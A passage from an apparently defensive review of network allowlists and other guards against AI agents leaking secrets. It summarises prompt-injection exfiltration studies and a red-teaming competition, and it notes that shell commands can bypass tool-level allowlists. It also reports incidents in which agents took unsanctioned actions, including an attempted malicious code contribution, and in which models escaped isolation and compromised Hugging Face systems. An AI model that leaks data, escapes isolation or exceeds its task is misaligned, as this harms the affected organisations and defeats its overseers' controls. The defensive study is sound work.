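With both prompt defences, 17 of 30 runs still leaked (57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 73%). Even a 39% leak rate is far too high for patient records.

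The allowlist faced 30 attempts and blocked all of them. If those were 30 independent trials, the highest leak rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

However, every attempt went to the same blocked domain, which Lan and colleagues chose and which was clearly outside their four-entry allowlist. A working allowlist blocks the same domain every time, so a thousand more runs would lower the calculated bound without adding any information about other destinations.

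The allowlist blocked requests to an unlisted destination from an agent that had already accepted the injected instruction, which the prompt defences often failed to do. The trial did not test whether the agent could send the key to one of the four permitted domains, or, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, through name lookups. Both are residual paths that need their own measures, such as download-only rules for the permitted domains and an allowlist for lookups.

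Lan and colleagues call the allowlist a network-layer defence, but it ran when the agent called its web tool. That was enough for an agent whose outside requests all went through the tool, but an agent on a cluster can bypass the check by running shell commands that open their own connections.

Attempts also fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with another, even though a filter that checks a request after the model has produced it should not change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter checks for it, but the model could not know about that check if the filter works as they describe. The fall is too large to be due to chance. The software may have counted attempts differently in those conditions.

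The zero leak rates for the random-text filter and for all the defences together are not evidence that either would stop a leak, because neither faced any attempts. The allowlist result does not have this problem.

### Why leak rates vary so much

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested six models, including the same small model, qwen2.5:7b, with imitation tools that recorded each request without sending it. Under ten kinds of openly worded attack, qwen2.5:7b leaked in 10% of trials, compared with 88.1% in Silent Egress. The agents differed in several ways. Rahman and Kim explicitly told theirs to keep the secret confidential and allowed only one action, while Lan and colleagues gave theirs little more than the format for using its tools.

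The wording of the attacks also made a large difference. A second set with the same aim but different wording raised leakage to 62.5% for qwen2.5:7b and from 0% to 40% for OpenAI's more capable gpt-4o. When Rahman and Kim repeated the gpt-4o test with identical settings, the rate was 31.9%. A centre therefore can't assume that any of these percentages applies to its own agents, which have different prompts, tools and material to read.

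The variation also limits what repeated runs can show. Rahman and Kim rewrote one attack five ways and ran each version ten times on gpt-4o. Success rates for the versions ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. When runs with the same wording tend to give the same result, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

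where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number with each wording, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here *ρ* is about 0.45² / (0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 0.8, so the 50 runs are worth

50 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 6 independent trials.

Lan and colleagues' allowlist test used the same destination in all 30 runs, so the correlation between runs (*ρ*) is 1 and the 30 runs count as one. An experimenter with time for 300 runs would learn more from testing 100 different combinations of attack and destination three times each than from testing ten combinations 30 times each.

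Rahman and Kim's own allowlist also had a leak rate of zero, but they describe this as true "by construction", because their experiment defines a leak as the secret reaching an untrusted host, which the list forbids. They did not measure how often real work can keep to a closed list of destinations. Many projects could probably do so only after staging their software and data, since most agent users in the Harvard measurements fetched something from outside the cluster.

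The experiment also tested an alternative to an allowlist, a guard that searched outgoing requests for the secret. The guard stopped every altered form of the secret that its designers had prepared for, but missed the secret in 20 of 60 trials that used other forms. Destination rules avoid this weakness because they do not have to recognize the secret.

Separating the agent's tasks also worked. Rahman and Kim split an agent into one part that chose the actions but never saw the web page and another that read the page but never held the secret. The split agent leaked the secret in none of 80 trials with the reworded attacks, and nine of ten harmless summaries were still satisfactory. A research group could do the same by using one agent session to read outside documentation and another, with no access to web pages, to work on patient data. This will be less convenient when the analysis depends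 on what the documentation says, and Rahman and Kim expect larger drawbacks for such tasks.

No data leaked in 48 trials of some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, although gpt-4o, used directly, had leaked data in up to 100% of trials with the same kinds of attack. The trials did not show which part of the product made the difference. A centre should therefore test the client and account its researchers use, and repeat the test when the provider changes either.

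### Stronger models and persistent attackers

A public competition tested more capable models on a much larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For coding agents, the kind most similar to those on research clusters, the rate across all models was 2.51%.

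These percentages do not measure the chance that an agent will leak data in ordinary use. The participants knew which action they had to cause and could see the conversation leading up to it, which a real attacker often cannot. But the totals include all their failed experiments, which lowers the rates. The competition measured how often a model was hijacked into taking a harmful action, so it does not show whether an allowlist would have stopped data from leaving.

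Attack success rates differ considerably depending on whether they are counted by attempt or by scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants eventually succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The scenario figure is relevant to access keys because a single successful attack may be enough to expose one. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that helped analyse the data, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

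CAISI had already examined persistence with an older model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI's *Technical Blog* (2025) reports that the average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

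which for *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25 is almost exactly 100%. The lower measured figure means that some tasks kept resisting while others failed easily. An average over all tasks can hide this, and it can also hide differences in harm. In CAISI's test, the task that involved stealing a large amount of user data had a low success rate but far more serious consequences than sending a harmless email.

Attacks designed for a particular model also did much better than standard ones. CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks on some of the test tasks and tried them on others, where they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The percentages are historical, but the difference still matters for testing. A centre can rerun published attacks to check whether an update has made its agents easier to attack, but a low success rate does not show how the agents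 would perform against someone who has studied them. It is safer to assume that some injected instructions will succeed when choosing the allowlist and the files an agent can read.

### Little evidence from working systems

*Caging the Agents* describes a separate allowlist for each of nine healthcare agents, but the company was still moving to that design, so the paper does not provide results from daily use of the allowlists. The first two versions of the agents' virtual machines had no limits on outgoing connections. The third, dated March 9, 2026, added filtering of name lookups and a log of outgoing connections.

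The measured results come from the auditing agent's checks two days later. Six of the nine machines had no problem above low severity. The four serious problems were fixed that day, but medium-severity ones, mostly credentials in scattered files, remained open on two machines. The paper gives no count of attempted leaks or blocked connections. Its claim to cover nine of 11 known attack patterns is based on matching each pattern to a control, without running the attacks. The paper therefore offers very little evidence on how well an allowlist works.

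Research papers leave much the same gap. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of 39 papers on the security of coding agents put only one under network egress control and one under execution records. The method in the egress paper filters messages between agents and limits the detail they disclose, so the paper does not test a network allowlist. The method in the execution records paper compares an agent's actions with those in earlier legitimate runs. The paper reports that this method stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, so it interrupted about one harmless run in 20.

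Rashidi acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive, and the egress category omits *Silent Egress*. The count is still a fair sign of where researchers have focused. Isolation, access control and attack benchmarks account for 17 of the 39 papers.

One result in the survey indirectly supports default deny. Researchers tested 1,709 published lists of commands that agents must not run and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of weakness. These lists restrict commands, not destinations, but whoever writes a network denylist also has to foresee everything harmful.

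### Unsanctioned actions with internet access on

In July 2026, some AI agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve a simulated cyber-security challenge. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. It had also turned off the model providers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those of publicly available products. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

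The ten runs make up 8.2% of the 122, but this is not a general rate of misbehaviour. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, which is also why many research centres allow it. Providing the tools beforehand would have met that need. The agents used an online file-transfer service and GitHub. A default-deny policy would block the file-transfer service unless someone had listed it, while GitHub would need a download-only rule. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls to this type of test, which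 its other evaluations already had.

The unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and 28, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of July 28. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This response was fast, but an agent sending data at only 5 megabits per second could transfer 162 GB in the three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran and is now introducing it.

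AISI's explanation of the agents' behaviour also applies to ordinary research work. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also went beyond the permitted limits in runs without this mistake. Researchers can remove one reason for an agent to do this by checking that it has the data, software and permissions it needs before leaving it to work.

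AISI had not told the agents to avoid this kind of internet use. One benchmark in Rashidi's survey suggests that stating such limits can help. Removing an explicit description of the authorized scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Researchers should state the limits, since this takes almost no effort, but they still need a network rule to enforce them.

### An alert that did not stop the work

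OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cyber-security evaluations overcame controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It says the models also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The incident shows that an environment's isolation depends on the security of every shared service inside it. An agent that gains control of a service also gains its network access, so each one needs its own outbound allowlist, prompt security updates and narrow permissions. A separate firewall at the edge of the environment can limit the damage if a service is compromised.

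Test systems need the same protection as systems in regular use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company's plan includes network and access protections for all research systems, regular automated security testing, better alerts and a centralized process for responding to incidents. A research centre could make a similar mistake by testing a new agent on a lightly protected node that still has access to the shared file system.

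Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Since the tool had detected the activity, the weak point was the staff's decision after the alert.

A centre can make it easier to decide when to disconnect an agent by writing down in advance which alerts require it. For example, staff could be required to disconnect an agent at any sign that it has reached a system outside its task, and to get a second person's agreement before restoring its connections. The staff member on duty should be able to disconnect the agent without proving that the alert is real.
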